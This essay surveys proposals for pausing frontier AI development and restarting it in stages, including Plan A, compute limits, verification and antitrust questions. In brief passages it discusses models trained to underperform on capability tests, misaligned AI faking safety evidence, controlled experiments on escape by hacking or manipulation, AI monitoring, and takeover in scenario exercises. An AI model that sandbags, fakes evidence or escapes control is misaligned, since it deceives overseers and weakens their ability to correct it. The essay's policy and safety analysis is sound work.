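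Forethought has three objections. The first is that detection may be too slow. If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks and another country needs several days to discover the cheating, the takeoff may be nearly over by then, or the cheater may already have moved its models and methods elsewhere. The cheater might also use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought suggests that every AI system in the world should have safeguards against doing this.

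Kokotajlo proposes making research in the large data centres public as it happens. If inspectors visited once a month, a company could do a lot between visits, or persuade a few officials that a dangerous experiment was harmless. If anyone could read the records immediately, rival companies and governments, which have the expertise and the motive to find violations, could look for them. This should speed up detection of cheating in declared data centres, as long as no one, including a government, has falsified the records.

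Forethought next objects that destroying the compute may also take too long, because the cheater could have prepared to defend its data centres or disabled the shutdown codes in advance. Keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres would help with two countries, but less with three. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy its share. China and Europe could also break the agreement together.

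### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The objection that most worries Forethought is that a government might refuse to destroy a rival's data centres even after the rival broke the pause agreement. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches its missiles expects the victim to launch in return. A country that destroys its rival's data centres should likewise expect to lose its own, so fear of retaliation would discourage it from punishing the violation.

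The losses would be enormous and certain. The countries would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly replace the lost data centres, and by then these could make up most of the physical economy. China might even weaken its own position by acting. Under Plan A, it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States by 2040. Forethought calculates that it would have only a tenth as much if both sides lost everything except the stocks they are allowed to keep in storage.

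Gan's game has the same weak point. A country that discovers a breakout will destroy the compute only if it expects a better outcome from that than from racing. Its threat to do so is believable if it thinks a race would probably kill everyone, but weak if years of safety research have convinced it that the danger is modest, even though the stock of compute is largest by then.

Kokotajlo agrees that the costs are huge and considers this an advantage, since neither country should be able to wreck the other's economy over a trade dispute. Governments would handle lesser violations with ordinary diplomacy. He concedes that someone might bet that the others won't carry out their threat. In his example, a new American president who favours AI accepts a company's argument that it can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries have doubts, but not enough to destroy their own economies,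 so the United States goes ahead.

He still considers this better than the present course, because the world would have had years to prepare and other governments would have judged the danger tolerable. But those governments could be wrong, and he says his team's main concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Players acted out a deal like Plan A in about ten exercises. In roughly two of them, a new administration abandoned the restrictions and misaligned AI took over. The exercises reflect the players' expectations, so they can't show how likely this is, but they do show one way an agreement could end without secret cheating.

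*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of Plan A, adds that a dangerous advance in AI would not be as easy to detect as a missile on radar, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. Each government would also worry that the other might use its power over the data centres for unrelated reasons, for instance if China came to depend less on AI than the United States did. According to the critique, Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point, and this would put both governments off signing. A member of the Plan A team replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even their loose arrangement would be better than none. The reply doesn't explain why a government would accept that arrangement.

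One way to make the threat believable, Forethought suggests, is to let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the problem of a hesitant president, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. False alarms would be hard to rule out without a clear signal to look for.

### Stopping compute from growing

Most of these difficulties arise because compute grows during the pause. If it stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling, monitoring that both countries could afford on the first day would remain affordable, and there would be far less new compute for anyone to threaten. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version of the plan that mainly limited compute might be easier to enforce.

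Kokotajlo called Forethought's proposal to stop building data centres and allow slow progress in algorithms "a very reasonable alternative". He still leans towards letting compute grow, because governments can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI system are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. If the safest method needed ten times as much compute, a world that kept building data centres could have enough within a year or two, while a world with a fixed supply would have to work ten times more slowly.

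## How would a restart in stages work?

When a pause ends, governments can lift the limits on building data centres while keeping those on improving algorithms, or the reverse. They also have to decide what to measure, who measures it and what evidence would justify loosening the limits. No government has tried a staged restart with AI, so the existing designs are only proposals.

The simplest way to restart in stages is to raise a cap on training compute in steps, as Finke proposes. Raising the cap far enough ends the restrictions without anyone having to declare them over. But capability can keep growing under a fixed cap, because algorithms and training data keep improving. If better algorithms halved the compute a given model needed each year, then after five years an unchanged cap would allow models that would have needed 32 times as much compute at the start. Governments might have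 to lower the cap to keep capability from rising. Finke also expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition would raise the cap, whether or not AI has become safer, while opponents of AI might work to keep a cap that was no longer needed.

### Plan A's first restart

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, limits capability directly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power across more companies and countries. In the scenario, governments shut down large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together at the same rate. Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train the models and sell access to them, and people everywhere can use them.

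The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, explains how outsiders would check this. Training and experiments would happen only in research data centres, where American and Chinese auditors would have their own monitoring devices. Separate inference data centres would run approved models for customers. An AI system that helps with AI research could run only in the research centres. One that designs robots or does research relevant to engineered pandemics could run in the inference centres, but its operators would have to keep records of what it did. Most other uses could stay private.

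The research centres would keep model weights and some training data secret. Almost everything else, including code and the models' written reasoning, would go into an internal database, and anyone could ask for material from it. Members of the public could also buy time on the research chips to run their own experiments.

Only about one megabyte a second could leave the research centres, to stop anyone from quickly smuggling out a model's weights. At that speed, a thief who had the whole connection could steal a one-terabyte model in under 12 days. A model a thousand times larger would take about 32 years, so Astral Codex Ten's claim that theft over the network would take decades is true only of enormous models. The thief would also have to outbid other users for the connection, and disguise the weights because everything that leaves becomes public. A better target might be the much faster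 connection that carries finished models to the inference centres.

A company could try to exceed the ceiling by presenting a forbidden training run as a permitted one. Public records make this risky because the company can't predict who will examine them or how. But they also give companies a reason to avoid tests that might embarrass them. The supplement calls this "safety theater", and it could mean the ceiling is based on evidence that looks better than it is.

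The two governments would still have to agree on when to raise the ceiling and which methods to allow. For example, in 2031 of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Safety cases at that point depend on testing a model before release, and a model that keeps learning afterwards could gain untested abilities. Chinese regulators want to allow the method and American ones want to ban it. The dispute reaches the US president, who bargains with Xi Jinping until both countries agree to a ban. In the scenario, methods are generally off limits if most countries, weighted by bargaining power, think them unsafe.

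The critic who faulted Plan A for having no procedure for such disputes contrasts this bargaining with the World Trade Organization's rules for settling trade disputes. Without such rules, a government could get a higher ceiling by offering something unrelated to safety.

### The second stop and the second restart

In the mid-2030s the ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also build some deliberately misaligned models under strict controls to learn how well such a model could escape by hacking or manipulation.

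Stopping at this level gives researchers powerful help with alignment, but it also leaves a cheater closer to dangerous capabilities. *AI breakout time* argues that the last fifth of the way to those capabilities takes less time than the fifth before it, because each model speeds up work on the next. A higher ceiling therefore requires cheating to be detected faster.

In the scenario, development resumes around 2040, once people are very sure that the AI systems are aligned. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments would first give aligned AI control over a few critical things, including nuclear weapons, while people continued to make ordinary policy. Building superintelligence would require stronger evidence, because a method that works on expert-level AI might fail on something much smarter. Alexander says the scenario moves to superintelligence soon after the handover mainly for the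 sake of the story. He thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise it.

That would leave the date of the final restart largely to AI, which would also do most of the research behind it. If the models were misaligned, they could produce convincing but false evidence that they were safe. Under the plan, they would therefore start with work that people can check, and be trusted with more only once there is good reason to think they are not faking their research. Nate Soares doubts this would be enough. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, he predicts that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He still sees some value in trying, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down entirely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is more hopeful, and thinks the monitoring and openness would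 help even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly.

### Four steps for the United States

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed steps the United States could take without waiting for China. Its members spent most of a week on the proposals and call them tentative. The government would start with the rule that needs the least preparation and move on to more demanding ones.

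A restart in stages would begin with a full pause, including on models that companies keep to themselves. One way to enforce the pause is to make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training but still let them earn money. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the L.A. Times in *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that he did not expect a pause on new models to slow growth much. Auditors would check how the chips were being used, although interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Companies could still stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

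The AI Futures Project sees the full pause as a stopgap until training can resume under a better rule. It offers two candidates, minimum compute shares or a limit on which models may help with AI research, and recommends using only one of them.

If a restart plan set minimum shares for how a company uses its compute, the company might have to use at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent to improve capabilities. A company could get around this limit by having a customer do its research. For example, the customer could run the company's model, grade the results and sell them back as training data. To prevent this, the proposal would bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

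Safety research is harder to police, because much of it also improves capabilities. The proposal would make companies publish the code and results, so that auditors wouldn't have to separate the two. A company that used its safety share to build better models would then be giving that research to its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent, let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold details, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

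These shares would slow AI less than they might appear to. In Gan's model, a company at full speed uses half its compute for capability research. Cutting that to 5 percent would make research about 3.2 times slower, since its speed is proportional to the square root of compute. But compute would keep growing, so an 18-month takeoff would last about 33 months, rather than the 57 months that a constant 3.2-fold slowdown would imply. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute, which would shorten the takeoff to about 28 months.

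The government would adjust the shares according to how fast capabilities were rising, which it would measure with many tests, some of them private. A company that wanted looser limits could train its models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could look for this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks, which should reveal hidden ability. They could also have other AI systems search the company's records for signs that it had trained models to do badly.

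The alternative to compute shares is to let companies train new models but allow only older ones to help with AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests a minimum age of nine months, about 20 times the 14-day wait Anthropic has announced for itself. If a company finished a better model every three months, its researchers would always be using a model three generations behind the newest. Each model becomes available for research once it is old enough, so nobody has to decide when to loosen the rule.

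The lag has the most effect when AI is improving quickly, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to oppose the lag. The public would also get new models before the companies could use them for research. But auditors would have to judge whether a model was helping with AI research, and if safety research were exempt, companies would try to pass capability work off as safety work. They might also keep updating an old model and claim that its age had not changed, so the rule would have to treat a substantial update as a new model. In Gan's comparison, a rule like this slightly raised global risk when a rival was racing.

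The final step is to limit risk directly. Several outside groups would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe over the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company with a strong safety case could move faster, so it would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they needed ten times as much compute. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best of the four rules if the government ran it well.

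The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company's risk of causing a catastrophe to 1 percent a month. Three companies at that limit would together run a 40 percent risk over 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹). The project acknowledges how high this is. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Over 34 months, the combined risk would reach 64 percent, so a slow restart would need a lower monthly limit.

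Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use biased estimates to punish a company it disliked. Both would be harder with compute shares, which auditors can count. Assessors would also need much better access than they have now. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how the evaluation group METR prepared a report on the risks from frontier models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the information.

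The sequence could not go on indefinitely if China kept racing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice its present lag, if it could not follow American work. It concludes that limits on compute or AI-run research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

The AI Futures Project would use similar steps in an international agreement, but expects the opening pause to be harder to verify. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* reports no known demonstration of a method that can reliably check that chips are only running finished models. Verification in later steps could depend more on people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes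 putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with access to code, work records and staff messages. The inspectors would probably notice if a company broke a ban on AI systems doing research by themselves.

Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a narrower approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would decide in advance the point at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, incentives would steer its resources away from the riskiest research and towards safety work or wider use of existing AI. This would sacrifice less if the danger turned out to be small, and Fist and Khan are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. But incentives might not be enough to redirect a company that expected to win a race.

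### Coordinated Pausing

An earlier design would stop and restart particular kinds of work instead of all frontier AI work. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that Schuett described to Marketplace, one company's failed test also makes its competitors pause related work. The developers then study the dangerous capability, put safeguards in place, and resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

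The cycle repeats whenever a model fails, so development moves forward in stages without a fixed timetable. Each restart also depends on addressing a specific danger. If a model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, for example, developers would need to show that their safeguards dealt with that ability, not that AI in general was safe.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed much of this pattern, except that its competitors had no duty to stop related work.

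The scheme depends on developers searching thoroughly for dangers. A failed test stops the developer's own work, so a developer has a reason to test lightly or to delay the tests its system is most likely to fail. Competitors could keep working by defining "related" work narrowly. A company that was falling behind might welcome a failure, since it would halt the leaders too. Outside auditors could reduce these problems by choosing the tests and deciding which projects had to stop.

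### Compute first or algorithms first?

Plan A would let compute grow and hold back most new algorithms. Forethought leans towards the reverse, to limit the overhang.

One argument for expanding compute before improving algorithms is that more efficient models may stop reasoning in a form people can read and instead reason in internal numbers, which the researchers call neuralese. If compute grows first, the world can build very capable AI while its reasoning is still readable, then use that AI to work out how to make neuralese systems safe. Developers would face the same problem sooner, and with less capable AI to help them, if algorithms improved first.

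Forethought accepts that this is a serious drawback, but argues that people will have to learn to align neuralese systems eventually, because otherwise someone could always try these powerful unused methods. This is a good reason to work on the problem at some point, but a weaker reason to start with it, when the available AI would be less able to help.

Leaks are another reason to release compute first. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives rough guesses for how much algorithmic progress would leak under different rules. The table applies these guesses to a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips, after legal developers have found methods that make training ten times as efficient. The calculation assumes that the leaked share applies to the exponent, so a 67 percent leak makes the hidden project 10^0.67, or about 4.7, times as efficient.

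| Rules for research | Share that leaks | Hidden project's gain | Same effect, with the old methods, as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everything is public | 67% | 4.7-fold | 7.0% of the chips |
| Researchers work on secure sites, and auditors publish edited reports | 47% | 3.0-fold | 4.4% of the chips |
| Researchers stay on site and cannot communicate with outsiders | 14% | 1.4-fold | 2.1% of the chips |

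Legal developers would still be far ahead, but a hidden project could become dangerous without overtaking them. The leaks might matter less than they appear to in the table if most new methods work only with huge amounts of compute. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

The order in which restrictions are lifted affects how much the public can see. Under Plan A, nearly all research can be published because few dangerous new methods are supposed to appear. If restrictions on algorithms were lifted first, there would be more reason to keep new algorithms secret, which would make it harder for outside experts to check whether the next step was safe. The AI Futures Project prefers openness because it considers bad regulation a bigger danger than hidden projects.

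Openness might not be safe even if Plan A works as intended. Another reader of the announcement expects researchers to publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would restrict advanced work to vetted researchers and criminalize spreading it. One of the plan's authors was willing to consider stricter rules but worried that they would make the public worse at judging AI's risks. A further objection is that either the American or the Chinese government could use such an algorithm in secret. Both would learn of it because, under this proposal, their officials would work in each other's laboratories.

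Whichever comes first, governments have to slow the spread of new algorithms, which is difficult to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a system in which companies submit their training code and inspectors look for forbidden methods. The system can't detect work on chips that inspectors haven't found. If new algorithms spread anyway, the damage should be smaller in a world that has stopped building data centres, because there will be less compute for using them. One variant of Plan A would rely entirely on limiting compute, tightly restricting the supply of chips while allowing algorithms to advance. Its proposer guesses that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

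Forethought's other main argument, that a freeze on compute is easier to reverse, depends on what governments would learn in the early years. They might find out whether inspectors could detect cheating quickly, whether hidden projects were a real threat and whether developers could design software to be useless outside huge data centres. If compute had already grown, its owners might stop governments from acting on what they learned. Forethought points out that Nvidia got American export controls on its chips lifted, and owners of a far larger industry would fight harder to keep it.

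But as Kokotajlo has pointed out, nobody can take back a leaked algorithm. Releasing algorithms first keeps options open only if the algorithms stay secret or are of little use without much compute. Until someone shows that one of these conditions holds, Forethought's argument is a stronger case for delaying new data centres than for releasing new algorithms.

The order also affects who would be willing to sign. In Plan A, the United States' share of the world's AI compute falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent and other countries' from 12 to 45 percent. Forethought worries that this shift would help China win a race if the deal collapsed. Freezing compute would preserve the American advantage, but it would also remove one of China's reasons to join.

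### Replacing the chips

In October 2026, researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would switch to making inference-only chips. This would restrict hardware even more tightly. The new chips would run models well but be impractical for training them. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in Mint that some chips could have an approved model's weights built into the hardware. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them while new models keep replacing old ones. A long pause would make them a better investment.

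Governments would gradually retire the old chips as the new ones arrived. Until the old chips were gone, inspectors would have to find nearly all of them and check that nobody was training on them. Fithian told Nautilus that sales and tax records would help, because companies rarely give up the tax savings from declaring expensive equipment. Large violations would also be hard to hide. Training GPT-6 Astra, for example, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

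New chips would be easier to control. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. It says secret factories for frontier chips are impossible today. Secret factories would become feasible if better algorithms eventually allowed dangerous training on simpler chips, so the paper suggests tracking chipmaking equipment as well.

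Algorithms could keep improving during a hardwired pause, since no inspector could find every small experiment on an ordinary computer. The restart would then begin with better algorithms and many inference chips, but few chips for training. The inference chips might still speed up AI development, because they could run existing models that help with research.

A restart would begin with a decision to make or release training chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest that even during the pause, countries could set up internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training chips openly for declared work. These could serve as the first stage of a restart, with governments adding chips as the evidence improved. A preserve with 10,000 chips would need 40 to 60 months for a training run like Astra's, but only four to six months if algorithms had become ten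 times as efficient. A number of chips that was safe at the start of the pause could therefore be far too high ten years later.

Some companies might also want to prevent a restart. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists. A new generation of models would bring them competition and greatly reduce the value of chips with the old models built in. By lobbying, these developers could prolong the pause after it was safe to end it, just as other companies could end it too soon.

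The slow restart would be a weakness if someone cheated. In Gan's model of an agreement, even a two-month delay greatly shortened the pause, and rebuilding a supply of training chips could take much longer. If everyone had given up their old chips, a cheater would face the same delay. But a country that had hidden 100,000 of them could start training at once, while its rivals waited for factories to make new ones.

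## Is a restart in stages feasible and safe?

The overhang argument is strongest if governments lift every limit at once. Defenders of a pause reply that governments could lift the limits in stages, because a government that can stop companies from training models should also be able to ration their compute when training resumes. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* also calls for a pause on hardware improvements, so that less overhang builds up. The campaign group would keep the pause until there is broad agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely.

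### Gradual or sudden lifting

By Gan's numbers, a restart need not be fast. After a one-year pause, a company has four times as much compute as before. Suppose it used half its compute for capability research before the pause, and the rules now allow it to use an eighth. It then has the same amount of research compute as before the pause, and AI advances at its old pace.

But the extra compute is still there. If the rules collapsed and the company went back to using half its compute for capability research, the research would immediately run twice as fast. After a decade of growth like Plan A's, it would run about 100 times as fast. This is why Forethought compares unused capacity to dry tinder. Restarting in stages makes a very fast takeoff less likely, but if a stage goes wrong, the takeoff could be much faster than it would have been without the pause.

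Critics also doubt that governments would follow an orderly schedule. *We're not ready*, a 2023 post, warned that a call for a pause could produce only a partial one, which might end without anyone planning a restart. Developers might find new methods that the pause did not cover. Governments might accept safeguards that looked good but were too weak, or decide that the pause's supporters had raised a false alarm. According to the post, progress in such cases would be extraordinarily fast and the international race more intense.

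Whether governments would skip stages to beat a rival depends partly on how dangerous they think it is to go ahead alone. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives an example in the March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes, 60 percent if your rival gets there first, and 10 percent if both go slowly. You have good reason to rush if your rival does, but if your rival goes slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so you may be better off going slowly too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

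The game in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* had a different result because it set the risk at only 20 percent when one country advances and the other pauses. If the other scores stay the same, breaking a mutual pause stops being worthwhile once that risk exceeds 34 percent. Leaders who believe the risk is higher than that have a reason to keep to the stages even without inspections, if they trust their rivals to do the same. Carlsmith warns that a leader who does not believe in the danger may rush regardless of what others do.

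### Can a government keep both a risk limit and a deadline?

A staged restart has to be slow enough to be safe but still stay ahead of a rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government can promise both before it knows how productive safety research will be.

The risk limit is a combined hazard of about 4.9 percent a month for three companies, or 1.6 percent each. Under the deadline, each level of capability can arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, because the rival would catch up in roughly that time. A takeoff that would have lasted 18 months can therefore last up to 30.

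The last model is the hardest to bring under the limit. Without any safety research, its state hazard alone would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. This one implies an average wait of about 11 days for a catastrophe.) Safety researchers would have to halve this hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the limit.

If all compute goes to safety research, and the research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months. The job then takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. If the research is only 57 percent as productive, the job takes all 30 months and leaves no compute for building the models. Below that level, no rule can satisfy both promises.

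Gan assumes the productivity described earlier, in which a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. The minimum of 57 percent corresponds to removing about 4.8 percent a month. Nobody knows whether real safety research removes more or less than that.

### Learn, then replay

Gan's proposal, "learn-then-replay", begins with a year in which companies use all their compute for safety research. They keep their existing models but do not improve them or serve customers.

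Development restarts in month 12. An eighth of the compute is now enough to repeat the full-speed path, so every milestone arrives exactly a year late. Because of the overhang that Belrose feared, the other seven-eighths can continue to support safety research until the takeoff ends in month 30.

Monthly hazard doubles when development resumes, because step hazard returns, and then rises as the models become more capable. At the lowest productivity at which the plan works, hazard reaches the limit just as the last model arrives.

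That lowest productivity is 69 percent of Gan's assumption. At that level, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the chance is 2 percent. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of Gan's assumption, the results do not show whether another rule could keep both promises.

The risk limit alone gives much weaker protection. Companies that stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months would together run a 77 percent risk. Learn-then-replay does better because hazard stays well below the limit for most of the takeoff.

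The plan is expensive for customers, who get no AI services for two and a half years. Gan also considers cheaper versions.

| Version | Lowest productivity at which it works | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Risk at Gan's assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of learning, then all spare compute for safety | 69% | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| A year of learning, then the usual 5% for safety | 108% | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
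| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% for safety | 100% | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |

The five-year losses look small because AI services become far more valuable later in the period. A 13 percent loss over five years is about 1.8 times the total value customers would have received in the first two years at full speed.

Companies would also lose their income from those customers. Gan assumes that their compute would still quadruple every year, but it is unclear who would pay for this. If compute stopped growing during the year of learning, the replay would need half of their compute instead of an eighth.

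The next table extends Gan's calculation to this case and several others. The percentages are again relative to Gan's assumed productivity.

| Assumption | No rule works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 57% | 69% |
| Compute does not grow during the first year | 57% | 78% |
| The rival needs 9 months to catch up | 64% | 78% |
| The rival needs 6 months to catch up | 72% | 91% |
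| The limit is 1% a month per company | 64% | 77% |
| The limit is 0.1% a month per company | 97% | 110% |
| The risk at full speed is 10%, not 75% | 21% | 32% |

The two promises are much harder to keep together if the catch-up time is shorter, and much easier if the starting risk is lower. The effect of starting risk helps explain why people who disagree about the danger of AI also disagree about whether a restart could be safe.

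If safety research is too weak, the government has to break its promise on either the schedule or the risk limit. Slowing development to stay within the risk limit would cause a delay of 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. Fixed shares of compute would keep development on schedule, but the risk would be higher than planned. If safety research achieved nothing, the chance of catastrophe would be 5.4 percentage points higher with fixed shares than at full speed, and 16.8 points higher if only older models were allowed to help with AI research.

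Learn-then-replay also depends on early lessons still applying to later models. If half of what researchers knew became useless over the takeoff, the plan would work only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes. A government could use the year of learning to check how productive the research was, but only if it could measure how much safer AI had become.

### Measuring the risk

A company's track record is weak evidence of whether its risk of a catastrophe is under a limit of 1.6 percent a month. Even at four times that risk, the company would have about a 45 percent chance of getting through a year without one. So assessors have to judge the danger of models and training runs that do not exist yet.

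They would also have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps, so it is hard to say when it becomes irreversible. If assessors wait until a billion people have died, governments may have long since lost the power to intervene. An earlier sign would be that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centres. Using that sign would leave more time to act, but it is somewhat vague and harder to agree on.

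Outside assessors currently know too little about the companies to make such judgements well. A METR employee writes in Planned Obsolescence that METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, but had to connect each question to a specific danger before the company would answer. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints by asking whether anyone knew of any unlocked doors. Making all AI research public would solve much of this problem, but it would expose extremely valuable company secrets and remove a large part of the United States' lead. The employee expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

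IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and allow it to place staff inside AI companies. CAISI would also work out in advance what level of risk is unacceptable. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies start practising now by setting aside 5 to 20 percent of their compute for published safety research.

These steps would improve the estimates, but an assessor's figure could still be several times too high or too low. A cautious government would therefore begin with stages that would be safe even if the hazard were that much higher than estimated. In Gan's scenario, the last few months of the takeoff would not be safe with an error that large, but the year of learning would be, because the existing model's hazard is only about a twentieth of the limit.

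### Telling safety research from capability research

Learn-then-replay depends heavily on this distinction, because nearly all compute goes to safety research for 30 months. If a tenth of the compute in the first year really went to capability research, AI would advance at about 45 percent of full speed, since research speed grows with the square root of compute. By the end of the year, it would have made about a tenth of the capability gain that was supposed to come later.

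The plan could probably still work with that much cheating in the first year. The same diversion during the replay would speed up development by about a third, which would be much more dangerous near the end.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argues that safety and capability research are almost inseparable. For example, one of the main methods for making language models follow instructions also made them much more useful. The AI Futures Project would rather make companies publish the work, but it also suggests having auditors check that the research is about safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's models. The government could then adjust the required share of compute. This would keep more secrets inside the company but bring back the problem of relying on the auditors' judgement.

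### Who approves each stage?

Within one country, the approver can be a regulator that does not build AI. Carlsmith compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without making them. Companies could show the regulator their methods without revealing them to each other, and could keep competing.

An international approver would find it much harder to be neutral. If its staff included Chinese experts, the United States would probably assume that China would learn whatever American companies showed them. Leaked methods could also help secret projects, which would shorten how long restrictions could last. Inspectors may need to know exactly how a company plans to train its next model before they can approve a restart, whereas during a complete halt they mainly need to know that nobody is training a forbidden model.

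Countries could avoid this problem by sharing their methods openly, as Plan A proposes, but the leader would give up much of its advantage. New verification technology might eventually let a company prove that it had met a safety standard without revealing how. Until then, each new stage could reopen the dispute.

Approval also gives power to whoever grants it. A government could hold back a company it disliked, and each stage would give it another chance to do so. Even a short delay could matter, because progress at the end of Gan's takeoff is so fast that a company one month behind the leader would still have a quarter of the capability gain left to make.

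Belrose goes further and would oppose a global pause even if it were achievable, because an institution strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. Carlsmith shares some of this concern, especially about plans that put all advanced AI development into one project or let one country enforce the rules through overwhelming military power. PauseAI does not propose putting development in a single organisation, which would create a single point of failure, but it would leave the question open until a pause was in place. Miotti, by contrast, would let one international institution do the research that everyone else has to stop.

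But continuing the race could concentrate power too. IFP warns that a company that automates its research might keep for itself models far more capable than anything the public can use, which could give it great economic power or a large advantage in hacking. Carlsmith does not think it is obvious whether restrictions would make the concentration of power better or worse overall. Possible safeguards include dividing oversight among independent bodies, making their powers expire unless renewed, and requiring openness. The most important safeguard is probably to keep the body that approves new models from controlling them.

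### Antitrust law

Companies might try to agree on the stages among themselves. They could decide, for example, that any model able to hack at a certain level must pass specific safety tests before its developer continues. Whether such an agreement would be legal in the United States would depend largely on how a court classified it, according to Holland & Knight.

If the court decided that the agreement's only purpose was to restrict production, it would be automatically illegal, and evidence that it made AI safer probably would not change that. If the restriction was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable would therefore carry less legal risk than an agreement to slow down. A shared timetable for restarting looks more like an agreement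 to slow down, because it determines when each competitor may develop its next product.

Existing law gives joint research only partial protection from antitrust liability. Amodei has suggested that the government could mediate between the companies or waive some antitrust rules. A broad waiver could let the leading companies protect themselves from competition, so any waiver would have to be limited to specific safety measures.

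These rules are mainly a problem for a restart that the companies run themselves. If a law sets the same stages for everyone, the companies can follow it without an agreement with each other. A company can also take some steps alone, such as letting outside evaluators work inside it.

### What divides the main positions

| | Preferred approach |
|---|---|
| MIRI | Halt dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risks, and keep today's safe uses |
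| AI Futures Project | Slow development at home if necessary, and raise the limits jointly with China if possible |
| Carlsmith | Build the ability to stop development, and decide again before each new level of capability |
| IFP | Prepare now, and redirect research only if it crosses a danger threshold |
| Belrose | Avoid a pause, so that AI improves gradually and researchers can correct its faults |

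The deepest disagreement is about how dangerous present methods are. MIRI (2026) believes that if anyone builds superhuman AI with them, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. If that is right, restarting in stages would most likely end in catastrophe, just as a race would, unless researchers find better methods along the way. Belrose thinks that work on alignment has gone well and that nearly all the danger comes from sudden jumps in capability. On that view, a pause could create the main danger by causing such a jump.

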